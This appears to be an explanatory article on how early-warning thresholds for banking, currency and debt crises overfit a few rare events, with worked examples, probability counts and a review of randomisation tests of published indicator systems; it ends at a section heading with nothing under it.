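# Overfitting crisis warning thresholds to a few rare events

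## Crisis thresholds and the shortage of crises

Early warning systems for financial crises are statistical methods for detecting signs of a coming banking, currency or government debt crisis in economic data. Most use indicators, which are economic series that tend to move before a crisis, such as credit relative to gross domestic product (GDP), and give a warning when an indicator rises above a threshold. Researchers usually choose the threshold that would have worked best before the crises on record. But crises are rare, many of them struck several countries at once, and economists have dozens of indicators to choose from, so a threshold can fit the past closely and still fail at the next crisis. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence, who now set thresholds for dangerous abilities in AI models, have even less of a record to work from.

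Officials use crisis thresholds to make policy. The Basel III banking rules use the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend, in setting an extra layer of bank capital (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018, *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*). When the European Parliament adopted the rules for the European Union's scoreboard of macroeconomic imbalances in September 2011, it left the European Commission to choose the indicators and a method for finding their critical values. Officials get no warning of a crisis if a threshold is too high, and banks and borrowers bear the cost of unnecessary regulation if it is too low.

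### From indicator to alarm

The signals approach, the simplest of the methods, goes back to Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. They tracked several indicators, each with its own threshold, and took any crossing as a warning that a currency crisis might come within 24 months. The economics behind this approach is fairly loose. Reinhart and Kaminsky (1999), in *The Twin Crises*, found that banking trouble typically comes before a currency crisis, and that crises tend to arrive as an economy enters a recession after a long boom. Credit or share prices may therefore signal danger when they are far from normal, but their ordinary ups and downs should mean little.

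Other methods need a threshold too. A logit model is a regression that combines several indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis, and somebody still has to decide how high that probability must be to trigger an alarm. The best threshold can look surprisingly low. It was a probability of about 11 per cent when Beutel and colleagues fitted a logit with ten indicators to their whole sample, in which just under 10 per cent of the quarters came shortly before a crisis.

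A warning counts as correct if it comes during the pre-crisis window, a set stretch of months or quarters before a crisis, so the system doesn't have to identify the exact quarter in which the crisis will start. Beutel and colleagues ran their window from the twelfth quarter before a crisis to the fifth, so that a correct warning comes no more than three years early and leaves at least a year for a policy to take effect. They excluded the last four quarters before the crisis, which belong neither to the window nor to calm times. They also excluded the crisis itself, because extreme readings during it mostly reflect a crisis that has already begun. Every remaining quarter in every country is either pre-crisis or calm, and in each one the indicator is either above its threshold or not.

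That gives a two-by-two table. Take an invented record of 200 quarters, 20 of them pre-crisis and 180 calm, and an indicator that stood above its threshold in 52 of the 200:

| | Pre-crisis quarters (20) | Calm quarters (180) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 hits | 36 false alarms |
| No warning | 4 misses | 144 correct silences |

The miss rate is 4 out of 20, or 0.2, and the false alarm rate is 36 out of 180, also 0.2. Each rate uses its own column as the base, so neither shows a policymaker that only 16 of the 52 warnings, or 31 per cent, were right. Calm quarters are so much more common that even a modest false alarm rate produces more wrong warnings than right ones.

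These are also shares of quarters, not of crises. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, tried to predict costly booms, which are booms in stock and property prices that end in a weak economy. They reported both shares for a worldwide measure of private credit. The measure was above its threshold in 82 per cent of the quarters leading up to a costly boom, and it gave at least one warning for 95 per cent of costly booms, either beforehand or in the first three quarters of the boom.

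### Two ways to score a threshold

Early studies ranked indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the share of pre-crisis quarters caught. In the invented record, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. An indicator with no connection to crises would exceed its threshold in the same share of pre-crisis quarters as other quarters and score about 1, so researchers looked for ratios well below 1.

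An indicator that rarely signals can still get an excellent ratio. If the threshold in the example is raised until only 4 of the 20 pre-crisis quarters and 2 of the 180 calm ones are above it, the ratio falls to about 0.06, less than a quarter of its earlier value, but the indicator now misses 80 per cent of the pre-crisis quarters. In *Modelling Macroeconomic Risk*, Gregor von Schweinitz (2013) describes the same problem in real applications, where minimising the ratio sometimes leads to a threshold that avoids nearly all false alarms but gives almost no weight to missed warnings.

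Later work therefore asks how much the policymaker minds each kind of error. The preference parameter μ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on missed crises, and 1 − μ is the weight on false alarms. The loss from using an indicator is

L = μ × miss rate + (1 − μ) × false alarm rate.

A policymaker can always do without the indicator. Never warning means a miss rate of 1 and no false alarms, a loss of μ. Always warning means the reverse, a loss of 1 − μ. The better of these two blind policies costs min(μ, 1 − μ), and relative usefulness measures how much of that cost the indicator saves:

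relative usefulness = 1 − L / min(μ, 1 − μ).

Perfect warnings score 1. An indicator that does no better than the blind policy scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the example, with both errors weighted equally at μ = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 and the relative usefulness is 1 − 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.6. The version that rarely signals scores only about 0.19, despite its excellent ratio.

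Some papers, including those by Alessi and Detken and by von Schweinitz, report the reduction in loss without dividing it by the loss under the blind policy. This figure is usually called "utility" or just "usefulness". At equal weights it is half of relative usefulness (0.3 in the example) and cannot exceed 0.5. The utility of 0.25 that Alessi and Detken found for their worldwide credit measure is therefore a relative usefulness of 0.5.

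An indicator's usefulness depends a good deal on μ. In the invented record both error rates are 0.2, so the loss is 0.2 whatever the weights. But a policymaker with μ = 0.8, who cares most about not missing a crisis, could get the same loss by warning all the time, so the indicator adds nothing. Alessi and Detken found a similar problem in real data. When the weights were lopsided, even indicators with noise-to-signal ratios as low as 0.12 brought only a marginal gain over ignoring them.

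They suspected that most central bankers put a weight below 0.5 on missing a crisis relative to raising a false alarm, though the crisis then under way might have changed that. They reasoned that a central bank that misses a boom can still soften the bust by loosening monetary policy, while one that ends a boom on a false alarm has to justify itself to the public. Beutel and colleagues used 0.5 as their baseline. Neither figure comes from the data, and the best threshold depends on the weight chosen.

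### How few crises there are

Both scores are estimates from past crises, and the main studies had few crises to work with. Reinhart and Kaminsky covered currency and banking crises in 15 developing and 5 industrial countries. Alessi and Detken studied 18 rich countries. Knedlik and von Schweinitz examined the European debt crisis in 11 euro area members, testing indicators that the European Commission, the European Central Bank and others had proposed for surveillance. Beutel and colleagues used a European crisis database and added the United States and Japan.

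| Study | Period | Countries | Crisis episodes | Candidate indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and Kaminsky | 1970–1995 | 20 | 76 currency crises, 26 banking crises | 16 |
| Alessi and Detken | 1970–2007 | 18 | 45 asset price booms, 29 of them costly | 89 versions of 18 variables |
| Knedlik and von Schweinitz | 1999–2011 | 11 | 5 government debt crises | 20 |
| Beutel and colleagues | 1970–2016 | 15 | 22 banking crises | 10 |

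Some of these counts overstate the evidence. Alessi and Detken could score their indicators on only 24 costly booms, because they needed early data to estimate trends and three years of GDP figures after each boom to tell whether it had been costly. They studied asset price booms partly because banking crises are so rare. By their count, two comparable earlier studies of banking crises had 15 and 13 events to evaluate.

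Reinhart and Kaminsky's sample of currency crises is the largest, and von Schweinitz describes the crises as scattered over time and regions. But the sample includes countries as varied as Bolivia, Denmark, Indonesia and Sweden. A researcher can usually find more crises by adding countries, but must then assume that the same warning signs apply to all of them.

Adding an indicator can even reduce the number of crises in the sample. Beutel and colleagues wanted to include the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, because there are good theoretical and empirical arguments for it. They left it out because the usable figures started only in 1980 and did not cover Ireland. Including it would have removed about 400 of some 1,800 observations, and with them five of the 13 crises before 2007 and the Irish crisis of 2008.

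### Why thousands of quarters do not help much

Even the large samples, such as the 1,779 country-quarters in Beutel and colleagues and the monthly data in Knedlik and von Schweinitz, consist almost entirely of calm periods. Beutel and colleagues had 1,608 calm quarters and 171 pre-crisis ones. The calm quarters help to estimate the false alarm rate but contain no information on the miss rate, which makes up half of the loss when the two rates are weighted equally. With those weights, one pre-crisis quarter moves the score as much as about nine calm ones.

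The 171 quarters are not independent evidence either. They come from eight-quarter windows before 22 crises. That would make 176, but five are missing because Britain's data begin in 1972, too late to cover most of the window before its 1973 crisis. A credit boom builds over years, so if credit was far above trend in one quarter, it was almost certainly above trend in the next, and the eight readings in a window provide little more information than one. Monthly data can be even more repetitive. Where Knedlik and von Schweinitz had only quarterly figures, they interpolated the monthly values, which added rows to the data but no information.

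This makes scores more fragile than the number of rows suggests. At eight quarters per crisis, the 20 pre-crisis quarters in the invented record would cover only two and a half crises. Suppose the 16 hits were the full windows of two crises. If the indicator had stayed low before one of them, the hits would drop to 8, the miss rate would rise to 0.6, and relative usefulness would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, enough to change the indicator's rating from good to poor.

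Countries also fall into crisis together. Of the 22 crises in the sample of Beutel and colleagues, seven began between the third quarter of 2007 and the end of 2008, and Spain's began in the next quarter. Another eight began between 1987 and 1991, including those in Sweden, France, Finland, Britain and Italy, which all began within three quarters of 1991. Two waves thus account for 16 of the 22 crises. The booms that Alessi and Detken studied also came in waves, which peaked in 1989, 2000 and early 2007. The last wave was too recent to classify when they wrote.

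The debt crises are the extreme case. All five started between February 2010 and August 2011, beginning with Greece and ending with Italy and Spain. With a 24-month window, some months in late 2009 counted as pre-crisis for all five countries. Von Schweinitz accepts that these crises were not independent, because a global shock hit economies, some of which were already vulnerable. Every crisis came at the end of the sample, so there was no way to fit thresholds on earlier crises and test them on later ones.

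When crises share a cause and a date, anything else that was unusual at that date looks like a warning sign. The oil price, for example, is a single world series, so all 15 countries in the 2007–08 wave have the same history of it. In the data of Beutel and colleagues, it was somewhat higher relative to trend in pre-crisis quarters than in calm ones, but this difference reflects only a handful of moments in world history, however many rows of data they fill. National indicators also move partly with the world economy, but they are more informative because a threshold on house prices has to separate Spain from Germany as well as 2006 from 1996.

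A standard formula from survey statistics gives a feel for the size of the problem. If n observations come in groups of m, and the correlation between members of a group is ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With ρ = 0.9 within each window of eight quarters, the 171 pre-crisis quarters are worth about 23, roughly the number of crises. Now treat the two waves as groups of eight crises with a correlation of 0.5, and the other six crises as independent. Each wave is then worth fewer than two crises, and the effective number for the whole sample is between nine and ten. At a correlation of 1 it would be eight. The values of ρ here are only illustrations, and 22 crises are too few to estimate the true ones with any precision. Still, it is hard to find plausible values that would bring the number anywhere near 171.

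The shortage of crises also affects logit models. Beutel and colleagues note that a logit model's estimates become less certain as the number of crises falls. In the extreme case, they note, the indicators separate the few crises perfectly from the calm periods, and the model's parameters can no longer be estimated properly. The model then fits past data perfectly because the data contain so few crises.

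### What a researcher can fit to the past

Overfitting means fitting the chance features of a sample as well as its lasting patterns, so that performance drops on new cases. Some drop is expected whenever the same crises are used both to choose a threshold and to evaluate it, because the choice favours the value that happened to suit those crises.

A thought experiment by Beutel and colleagues shows why a very high score on past data should cause suspicion. Suppose the true probability of a crisis is 80 per cent in half of all cases and 20 per cent in the other half, and a forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly warns whenever the probability is above 50 per cent. The forecaster will miss 20 per cent of the crises and give false alarms in 20 per cent of the calm cases, for a relative usefulness of 0.6. Nobody can do better except by luck. A model that scored 0.95 on a sample of these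 cases would have fitted the chance outcomes in that sample. Several of the machine learning models in their study scored above 0.95 on the data used to fit them, and did far worse on later quarters.

Researchers can adjust several things before they set the threshold, starting with the dates of the crises, which are less certain than they sound. Knedlik and von Schweinitz counted a debt crisis when a government's borrowing cost exceeded that of the safest euro-area states by about 2.75 percentage points, a cut-off they derived from the average and spread of their own data. Alessi and Detken called a boom costly if growth over the next three years fell at least three percentage points short of potential. They placed this cut-off close to the median to split the booms into two reasonable groups. Japan's boom of the late 1980s did not count as costly under that rule, so they reclassified it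 by hand, which was sensible given the lost decade that followed. Beutel and colleagues kept only crises with at least partly domestic origins. Of the four changes they made to test their results, switching to another crisis database made the most difference.

The length of the warning window also varies between studies. Reinhart and Kaminsky used the 24 months before a currency crisis, but for banking crises they accepted warnings from 12 months before the start to 12 months after it. Alessi and Detken looked six quarters ahead.

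Researchers also choose the indicator and its transformation, the form in which it enters the comparison. Credit can appear as a growth rate over one year or six quarters, as a ratio to GDP, or as a gap from a trend, which itself depends on how smooth the researcher wants it to be. Alessi and Detken turned 18 variables into 89 indicators this way. For each indicator they tried 19 thresholds, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its own past values in steps of five. That makes 1,691 combinations of indicator and threshold, judged on 24 costly booms. Trying three lists of crisis dates and three window lengths as well would bring the count above 15,000. Many of these rules are near-copies, so the number of distinct attempts is much smaller, but it is still large enough for an unrelated indicator to look good by chance.

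Alessi and Detken also had to choose how to group countries. They first let each country have its own percentile, then imposed one percentile on all 18 countries, and then one on the eight in the euro area. With μ = 0.4 and separate percentiles, consumption growth was among the best indicators across the 18 countries. Under a common percentile, the worldwide credit measure ranked first. They acknowledged that, although they updated trends and threshold values using only past data at each date, they chose the percentiles afterwards, with all the booms in view. Choosing the percentiles in real time would have required at least one earlier costly boom at every date.

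A researcher acting in good faith may drop an indicator that "does not work", or lengthen a window because the warnings came a little early. Either change tunes the system to the same few crises, and the published table will show only the final version. Beutel and colleagues tried to limit this by fixing their ten indicators and the transformations in advance, on economic grounds. But they made those choices knowing, as everyone in the field did by 2018, that credit and house prices had boomed before 2008.

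## Can chance explain a good fit? Calculations and randomisation tests

An indicator unrelated to crises can still fit the crises on record if its threshold is chosen to fit them as closely as possible. How easily this happens depends on the sample size, and for a sample as small as the euro debt crisis, simple counting gives the exact odds. Knedlik and von Schweinitz studied 11 countries in their 2012 paper, and five of them (Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Italy and Spain) fell into crisis.

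### Five crises in eleven countries

Leave the monthly data aside and give every country a single reading of some indicator, say its average over the whole period. Then rank the countries from the highest reading to the lowest. If the indicator is unrelated to crises, the five crisis countries are equally likely to be in any five of the 11 places. The number of ways to pick five places out of 11 is

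11! / (5! × 6!) = 462,

and in just one of the 462 do the crisis countries fill the top five places. An unrelated indicator therefore separates the two groups perfectly about 0.2 per cent of the time.

Researchers do not require a perfect fit, though. Suppose a researcher accepts any threshold that catches at least four of the five crises and raises at most one false alarm. Such a threshold exists whenever crisis countries hold at least four of the top five places. They hold all five in one ordering. They hold exactly four in 5 × 6 = 30 orderings, because the calm country can take any of the top five places and the remaining crisis country can take any of the six lower places. The total is 31 of the 462 orderings, or 6.7 per cent.

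Part of that 6.7 per cent comes from choosing the threshold afterwards. If the researcher had fixed it beforehand and four countries turned out to be above it, an equally good fit would require all four to be crisis countries, which happens in only 7 of the 462 orderings. If six countries were above it, only 6 orderings would fit as well. All 31 orderings count only if the threshold flags exactly five countries, and a researcher who already knows the outcome can always choose one that does.

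One miss in five and one false alarm in six give a relative usefulness of about 0.63 at equal weights, higher than the 0.5 of Alessi and Detken's worldwide credit measure. In 235 of the 462 orderings, just over half, the best threshold gives a relative usefulness of 0.3 or more. With so few countries, an unrelated indicator therefore typically scores roughly 0.3, so 0 is too low a benchmark.

### Twenty indicators

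Knedlik and von Schweinitz tested 20 indicators. One unrelated indicator fails the four-out-of-five standard with probability 431/462, or 0.933. If all 20 are unrelated to crises and independent of each other, the probability that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.933²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

So there is a 75 per cent chance of finding a "good" indicator in a set that contains none. A researcher might reasonably also accept an indicator that catches all five crises with two false alarms, since its relative usefulness is 0.67, slightly better than 0.63. This adds ten orderings and raises the chance to 84 per cent. If the researcher has no firm view on whether high or low values are dangerous, and accepts either, the chance is 94 per cent under the original standard alone.

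Economic indicators are rarely independent, and correlation lowers these figures. The extreme case is a set made up of exact copies:

| The 20 unrelated indicators | Chance that at least one passes | Average number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 75% | 1.3 |
| Ten pairs of copies | 50% | 1.3 |
| Five groups of four copies | 29% | 1.3 |
| All copies of one series | 6.7% | 1.3 |

The average number of passes is the same in every row. Correlated indicators produce a lucky fit less often, but when they do, several of them pass together. A reader may mistake this single coincidence for confirmation by several indicators. Knedlik and von Schweinitz's set contains three measures of private debt, which all did well and had similar scores. It also contains the current account balance and net foreign assets, which are roughly the sum of a country's past current account balances.

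The calculation also treats the countries as unconnected, which causes an error in the other direction. For example, the indicator could be the latitude of each country's capital. Athens, Lisbon, Madrid and Rome are the four southernmost of the 11 capitals, so any threshold between Rome and Vienna catches four of the five crises with no false alarms, for a relative usefulness of 0.8. By counting, the chance of this is 7 in 462, or 1.5 per cent. But Greece, Portugal, Spain and Italy have much in common besides latitude, and any indicator that separates southern Europe from northern will score the same 0.8, so a lucky fit is more likely than the count suggests.

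### How many tests were there?

The best-known standard correction for searches of this kind, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests an indicator has to reach 0.25 per cent instead of 5 per cent. In the 11-country example, only perfect separation (0.22 per cent) meets this threshold, and it does so narrowly. With 24 or more tests, even perfect separation falls short, so no indicator could pass. Bonferroni is too strict when the indicators overlap, because it counts near-copies as separate tests. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the indicators that pass.

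Both methods depend on counting every test, and it is easy to miss some. *Revisiting the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate* (2026), a study of forecasting evidence from the Bank of England between 1870 and 1913, starts with ten predictors, tests each at up to six lags, and keeps the smallest p-value for each predictor. It then corrects for ten tests. But at the longest setting, each of those p-values is the smallest of six, so the search covered 60 tests. A Bonferroni correction would set the significance threshold at 0.5 per cent for ten tests and 0.08 per cent for 60. The study treats this step as exploratory and follows it with separate confirmatory tests.

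The choice of warning window adds attempts in the same way. House prices scored below zero in the euro debt data. Knedlik and von Schweinitz explain that the house price boom ended at the start of 2008 and the first debt crisis began in 2010, so any link between the two must take longer than their 24-month window. House prices might have looked useful with a window of three or four years. Knedlik and von Schweinitz could have defended that choice on economic grounds, but they kept to 24 months. A researcher who tries three windows and reports the best one has made three attempts with every indicator. If the three attempts were independent, an unrelated indicator's chance of passing would rise from 6.7 to 19 per cent, and at least one of 20 indicators would pass about 98 per cent of the time.

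Researchers sometimes search for a threshold without leaving any discarded results to count, because they look at a chart of the crises first and then run the one test that seems sensible. Medical researchers have the same problem with cut-offs for blood tests and tumour markers. When they pick the cut-off with the smallest p-value, other studies often fail to reproduce it.

A few economists have reported every predictor they tried. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested more than 60 potential causes and could not link most of the commonly cited ones to the countries that the crisis hit. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Predicting Crises, Part II* reports that only one of more than 60 candidates, the size of the earlier rise in share prices, was a robust predictor. The rise in property prices was not robust. If 60 candidates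 had no relation to the crisis, about three would still appear significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Staying significant in several versions of a model is a harder test, but one success out of 60 is still weak evidence. Rose and Spiegel (2011), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, later tried other measures of the crisis and other groups of countries. They again found few reliable indicators, and the clearest finding this time was that countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected.

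### Ten thousand artificial histories

Counting the possible histories works when every country has one reading. With thousands of monthly readings that drift slowly and crises that come in waves, the possible histories are too many to list and far from equally likely, but a computer can draw a large sample of them. In *Predicting financial crises*, El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2013) did this for earlier studies of currency and banking crises, costly asset price booms and the euro debt crisis. They started from the view that academics had never much favoured the signals approach because it could not distinguish a lucky fit from real predictive power.

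The test has four steps:

1. Create an artificial history in which crises and indicators have no connection, while each keeps its own statistical character. Crises still cluster in time and across countries, and indicators still move slowly if they did so in reality.
2. Fit the system to this history from scratch. Every indicator gets the threshold that works best for it. The composite indicator, a weighted share of the indicators that are giving a signal, gets new weights.
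3. Record the scores, and repeat the first two steps until there are 10,000 artificial histories.
4. Compare the real score with the 10,000. The p-value is the share of artificial histories that scored at least as well.

Refitting the thresholds in step 2 makes the comparison fair. The thresholds are chosen as freely for each artificial history as they were for the real one, so all the scores benefit equally from choosing thresholds afterwards. If unrelated indicators often reach 0.3 with their best thresholds, many of the 10,000 scores will be at least that high, and a real score of 0.3 will not be unusual.

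Step 1, breaking the connection between indicators and crises, is harder. One can reshuffle the crises and keep the original indicators, or simulate new indicators and keep the original crises. El-Shagi and colleagues chose between these methods according to what each dataset allowed.

For currency and banking crises, they reshuffled the crisis dates. Their data, an extended version of Reinhart and Kaminsky's, ran to June 2003 and contained 112 currency crises and 41 banking crises, mostly in emerging economies whose indicators were so volatile that it would be hard to build a realistic statistical model of them. They cut the calendar of crises into overlapping 12-month blocks, each covering all the countries, and joined randomly drawn blocks into a new calendar of the original length. This kept together crises that struck several countries within a few months of each other. Then they drew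 the countries at random too, so that a country with many crises in reality would not automatically have many in the artificial calendar.

El-Shagi and colleagues also needed to reshuffle the asset price booms, because some indicators had long gaps in some countries. But booms last several quarters, and cutting the calendar into blocks would have made too many of them begin or end at the same time. So they calculated from the data how likely a country was to be in a boom, given whether it had been in one the quarter before and how many countries were booming at that time. They started each artificial history from a randomly chosen real quarter and used these probabilities to generate the rest.

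Neither method would work for the euro debt crisis, because its single cluster of crises left nothing to shuffle. But the indicators were nearly complete and fairly stable, so El-Shagi and colleagues kept the real crisis dates and simulated the indicators. They split each indicator into a part common to all the countries and a national part, estimated how both parts usually evolve from month to month, and generated new series with random shocks. Finally, they gave each simulated series roughly the average and variability of the real series for that country, which turned out to matter a great deal. Greece's simulated foreign assets, for example, are about as low on average as its real ones.

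### Most of the main findings beat chance

Von Schweinitz included the paper in his thesis with its full tables. The scores below are utilities. Each is half the relative usefulness, except for booms, where missed booms had a weight of 0.4 and the maximum utility is 0.4 instead of 0.5.

| Composite indicator for | In-sample utility | p | Out-of-sample utility | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency crises | 0.168 | below 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
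| Banking crises | 0.176 | 0.002 | 0.125 | below 0.001 |
| Costly asset price booms | 0.149 | 0.010 | 0.197 | below 0.001 |
| Euro debt crises | 0.439 | below 0.001 | 0.362 | 0.386 |

All four composites beat chance on the data used to fit them, and three of the four did so out-of-sample. In every dataset, the composite had a higher in-sample utility than any single indicator. El-Shagi and colleagues concluded that earlier applications of the signals approach had produced meaningful results and that critics should reconsider the method. That is a fair reading of the table, because if the published systems had only been the result of lucky thresholds, the p-values in the third column would have been scattered between 0 and 1.

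The result is less robust with the noise-to-signal ratio instead of utility. By that measure, two of the four composites, those for banking crises and euro debt crises, were no better than chance in-sample.

Significance is also a poor guide to how useful an indicator is. The currency composite lost three quarters of its utility out-of-sample. The remaining 0.041 was very unlikely to be luck, but it amounts to a relative usefulness of 0.08, which means a policymaker using the composite would have avoided 8 per cent of the loss from ignoring all the indicators. For booms, utility rose out-of-sample, which El-Shagi and colleagues attribute partly to the long boom before 2008. That boom almost tripled the share of quarters in which a warning was correct, so there were fewer quarters in which a warning could be false.

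Their other conclusion was that indicators significant in-sample usually perform similarly well out-of-sample. The currency data give this only moderate support. Kaminsky and colleagues had named five variables with the best track record, and all five had p-values below 0.001 in-sample. El-Shagi and colleagues then updated the thresholds month by month from January 1996, using only earlier data, and scored the signals:

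| Indicator of currency crises | In-sample utility | Out-of-sample utility | Out-of-sample p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.136 | 0.041 | below 0.001 |
| Output | 0.086 | 0.088 | below 0.001 |
| Broad money relative to reserves | 0.082 | 0.011 | 0.192 |
| Share prices | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.184 |
| Exports | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.435 |

Only two of the five stayed significant out-of-sample. The score for exports fell from 0.074 to 0.007, which unrelated crises would equal or exceed 44 per cent of the time. Across all 17 currency indicators, ten were significant at the 5 per cent level in-sample. Five of those ten were also significant out-of-sample, compared with two of the other seven. For banking crises, six of the nine indicators that were significant in-sample were also significant out-of-sample, compared with two of the other eight. In-sample significance clearly makes out-of-sample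 significance more likely, but on these figures it does not come close to guaranteeing it.

El-Shagi and colleagues have a reasonable defence of the indicators that failed. The out-of-sample period was short, and one wave of emerging-market crises dominated it, so an indicator could have failed because that wave had different causes. By the same argument, output and the government deficit may have done well because they suited that wave.

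A set of indicators can also look stronger than it is. El-Shagi and colleagues judged sets using Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all the indicators. An unrelated indicator contributes 2 on average, so 50 of them should total about 100. The 50 boom indicators totalled 800. If they had been independent, chance could not have produced that total in any realistic number of tries. But they were versions of just 15 variables. In the artificial histories, which preserve the overlaps between indicators, about three in every 1,000 had a total at least as high. This is still good evidence, but far weaker than 50 independent results would have been.

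### High scores in the euro debt crisis

The euro debt data have the highest scores and are the hardest to interpret. Government deficits reached a utility of 0.41, the unemployment rate 0.34 and the current account 0.28. The composite reached 0.439, which is 88 per cent of the maximum. Knedlik and von Schweinitz checked their own composite by leaving out one country at a time when they set the thresholds, and its utility still averaged about 0.42. But they scored each set of thresholds on all 11 countries, including the ten used to set them, so a large drop was unlikely.

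Chance scores are high in these data too. The thesis plots the utilities that the composite reached with simulated indicators, on a scale from 0.2 to 0.5 for the euro debt crisis and from −0.05 to 0.2 for currency crises. It seems that a composite of meaningless indicators, fitted to the euro debt crisis, would typically score above 0.2, which is higher than the real composite's score for currency crises. The real euro composite scored 0.439, which almost none of the simulated ones reached.

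Even this advantage disappeared out-of-sample. No later crises were available, so El-Shagi and colleagues took the signals for each country from thresholds fitted to the other ten. The composite scored 0.362, which would be outstanding in any of the other datasets, but 39 per cent of the artificial histories did at least as well. Of the 17 indicators they could simulate, eight had been significant in-sample, but only the unemployment rate was still significant out-of-sample (p = 0.038). If all 17 indicators were unrelated to crises and the tests were independent, there would be a 58 per cent chance of at least one passing at the 5 per cent level. El-Shagi and colleagues say that the number of indicators may explain the result equally well.

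By this test, foreign assets are the clearest case of a good score that gives no evidence of predictive power. Their in-sample utility was 0.187, higher than that of any single indicator of currency crises, but their p-value was 0.977, because almost all simulated series with the same averages did better. The indicator was above its threshold for the entire period in Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and never in the other seven countries. The latitude of their capitals would separate the 11 countries in the same way. Since the signal never changed within a country, it could not show that 2010 was more dangerous than 2003. Its false alarms were the calm years of the four countries that later had a crisis.

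Whether an indicator deserves credit for picking the right countries is a matter of judgement. There are good theoretical reasons to think that a country that owes a great deal to foreigners is vulnerable to a global shock. On this view, lasting differences between countries are part of what an early warning system should detect. But the simulated indicators keep those differences, so they don't help a real indicator outperform the simulated ones. The out-of-sample test is stricter because it also treats each indicator's global ups and downs as known. This leaves little to predict, since the crisis was largely a global shock that hit weak economies. When El-Shagi and colleagues relaxed the test by no longer holding country differences fixed, the composite and most of the indicators that had been significant in-sample became significant out-of-sample as well.

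The evidence for the euro indicators therefore rests largely on a single ranking of 11 countries. If one indicator chosen in advance ranked crisis countries in all of the top four places, that would be fairly persuasive, because chance alone would produce this result only 1.5 per cent of the time. But among 20 independent indicators unrelated to crises, at least one would do this 26 per cent of the time. Knedlik and von Schweinitz seem to have had a similar worry. They recommended a composite with equal weights, although weights fitted to the past gave a higher utility (0.42 against 0.37). They did so because their data covered only one episode of debt crises, in five of the 11 countries, and the next crises might have other causes.

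### Why the same score can mean different things

Some of the results from the two datasets look odd side by side:

| Indicator | Crises | In-sample utility | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign assets | Euro debt | 0.187 | 0.977 |
| Real exchange rate | Currency | 0.136 | below 0.001 |
| Unit labour costs | Euro debt | 0.131 | 0.161 |
| Exports | Currency | 0.074 | below 0.001 |
| A banking crisis | Currency | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

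The real exchange rate and unit labour costs have almost the same utility, but one result is far beyond what luck produces and the other is unremarkable. The difference lies in how widely chance scores spread in each dataset, and the number of independent crises has a lot to do with that. At equal weights, relative usefulness is just the share of crises caught minus the false alarm rate. With n independent crises and far more calm observations, the probability that an unrelated indicator reaches a relative usefulness of d or more at its best threshold is roughly

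e^(−2nd²).

In the 11-country example, where counting gives the exact figure, an unrelated indicator reaches d = 0.3 about half the time. If the 22 crises in Beutel and colleagues' sample were independent, the formula would put the chance at about 2 per cent. If clustering makes them equivalent to ten independent crises, the chance is 17 per cent. With 112 independent crises, it is almost zero. Real crises are never fully independent, so these figures make large samples look more reliable than they are, but they show how quickly the meaning of a score changes with the number of independent crises.

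Slow-moving indicators are also more likely to fit well by chance. To score well, an indicator has to stay above its threshold for most of a pre-crisis window, often two years, and below it for most of the rest of the time. A series that jumps about from month to month will hardly ever do that by accident. A series that drifts slowly may cross its threshold once in a decade, and if the crossing happens to fall in the right year, every month of the window counts as a success. This is why El-Shagi and colleagues took care to preserve the movement of each series, and why they found that no single level of utility marks a good indicator in every dataset.

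The last row of the table shows the opposite case, a tiny score that is almost certainly not due to chance. A banking crisis, used as a warning of a currency crisis, gives a signal for only one month. Even if every currency crisis followed a banking crisis and there were no false alarms, the signal would cover only one of the 25 months in which a warning counts, and its utility would be 0.02. Its actual utility of 0.004 makes it useless as an alarm on its own, but the result supports the older finding that banking trouble tends to come before a currency crisis.

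Noise-to-signal ratios are also hard to compare. For currency crises, the composite fitted to this ratio had an in-sample value of 0.097 (p = 0.003). The euro debt composite had a nearly perfect ratio of 0.007, but its p-value was 0.112. In the euro data, even meaningless indicators could get an excellent ratio with a very high threshold.

### What the artificial histories leave out

The test chooses thresholds and weights again in each of the 10,000 histories, but it keeps the same indicators. If a researcher tried 60 series and published the best 17, the test does not account for the other 43. How much this matters depends on the p-value. The real exchange rate has p below 0.001, so a researcher would have to try more than 1,000 unrelated series to expect one that fits as well, and is unlikely to have tried that many. The euro area's current account had p = 0.030 in-sample, a result to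 be expected once in about 33 unrelated series.

Part of the indicator selection for the euro debt crisis took place in public. The lists of proposed indicators date from 2010 and 2011, when Greece, Ireland and Portugal were already in trouble and people were widely discussing the reasons. Knedlik and von Schweinitz used those lists rather than choosing indicators for their fit. But the people who wrote the lists had watched the crisis unfold, and reshuffling the data cannot correct for what they had learned from it.

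The crisis dates and window length also stay as they were in the original studies, so any fitting that went into them affects the real score but not the artificial ones. For the currency and banking crises, blocks of 12 months preserve clustering within a year but break up longer waves. The artificial crises may therefore be more scattered than the real ones, which would make high chance scores too rare and the p-values too small.

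Finally, El-Shagi and colleagues could use only 50 of Alessi and Detken's 89 indicators, because the asset price series were confidential. They also left out the global indicators, which do not differ between countries, so they did not test the worldwide credit measure.

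## Simulations and replications: fitted thresholds against thresholds fixed in advance

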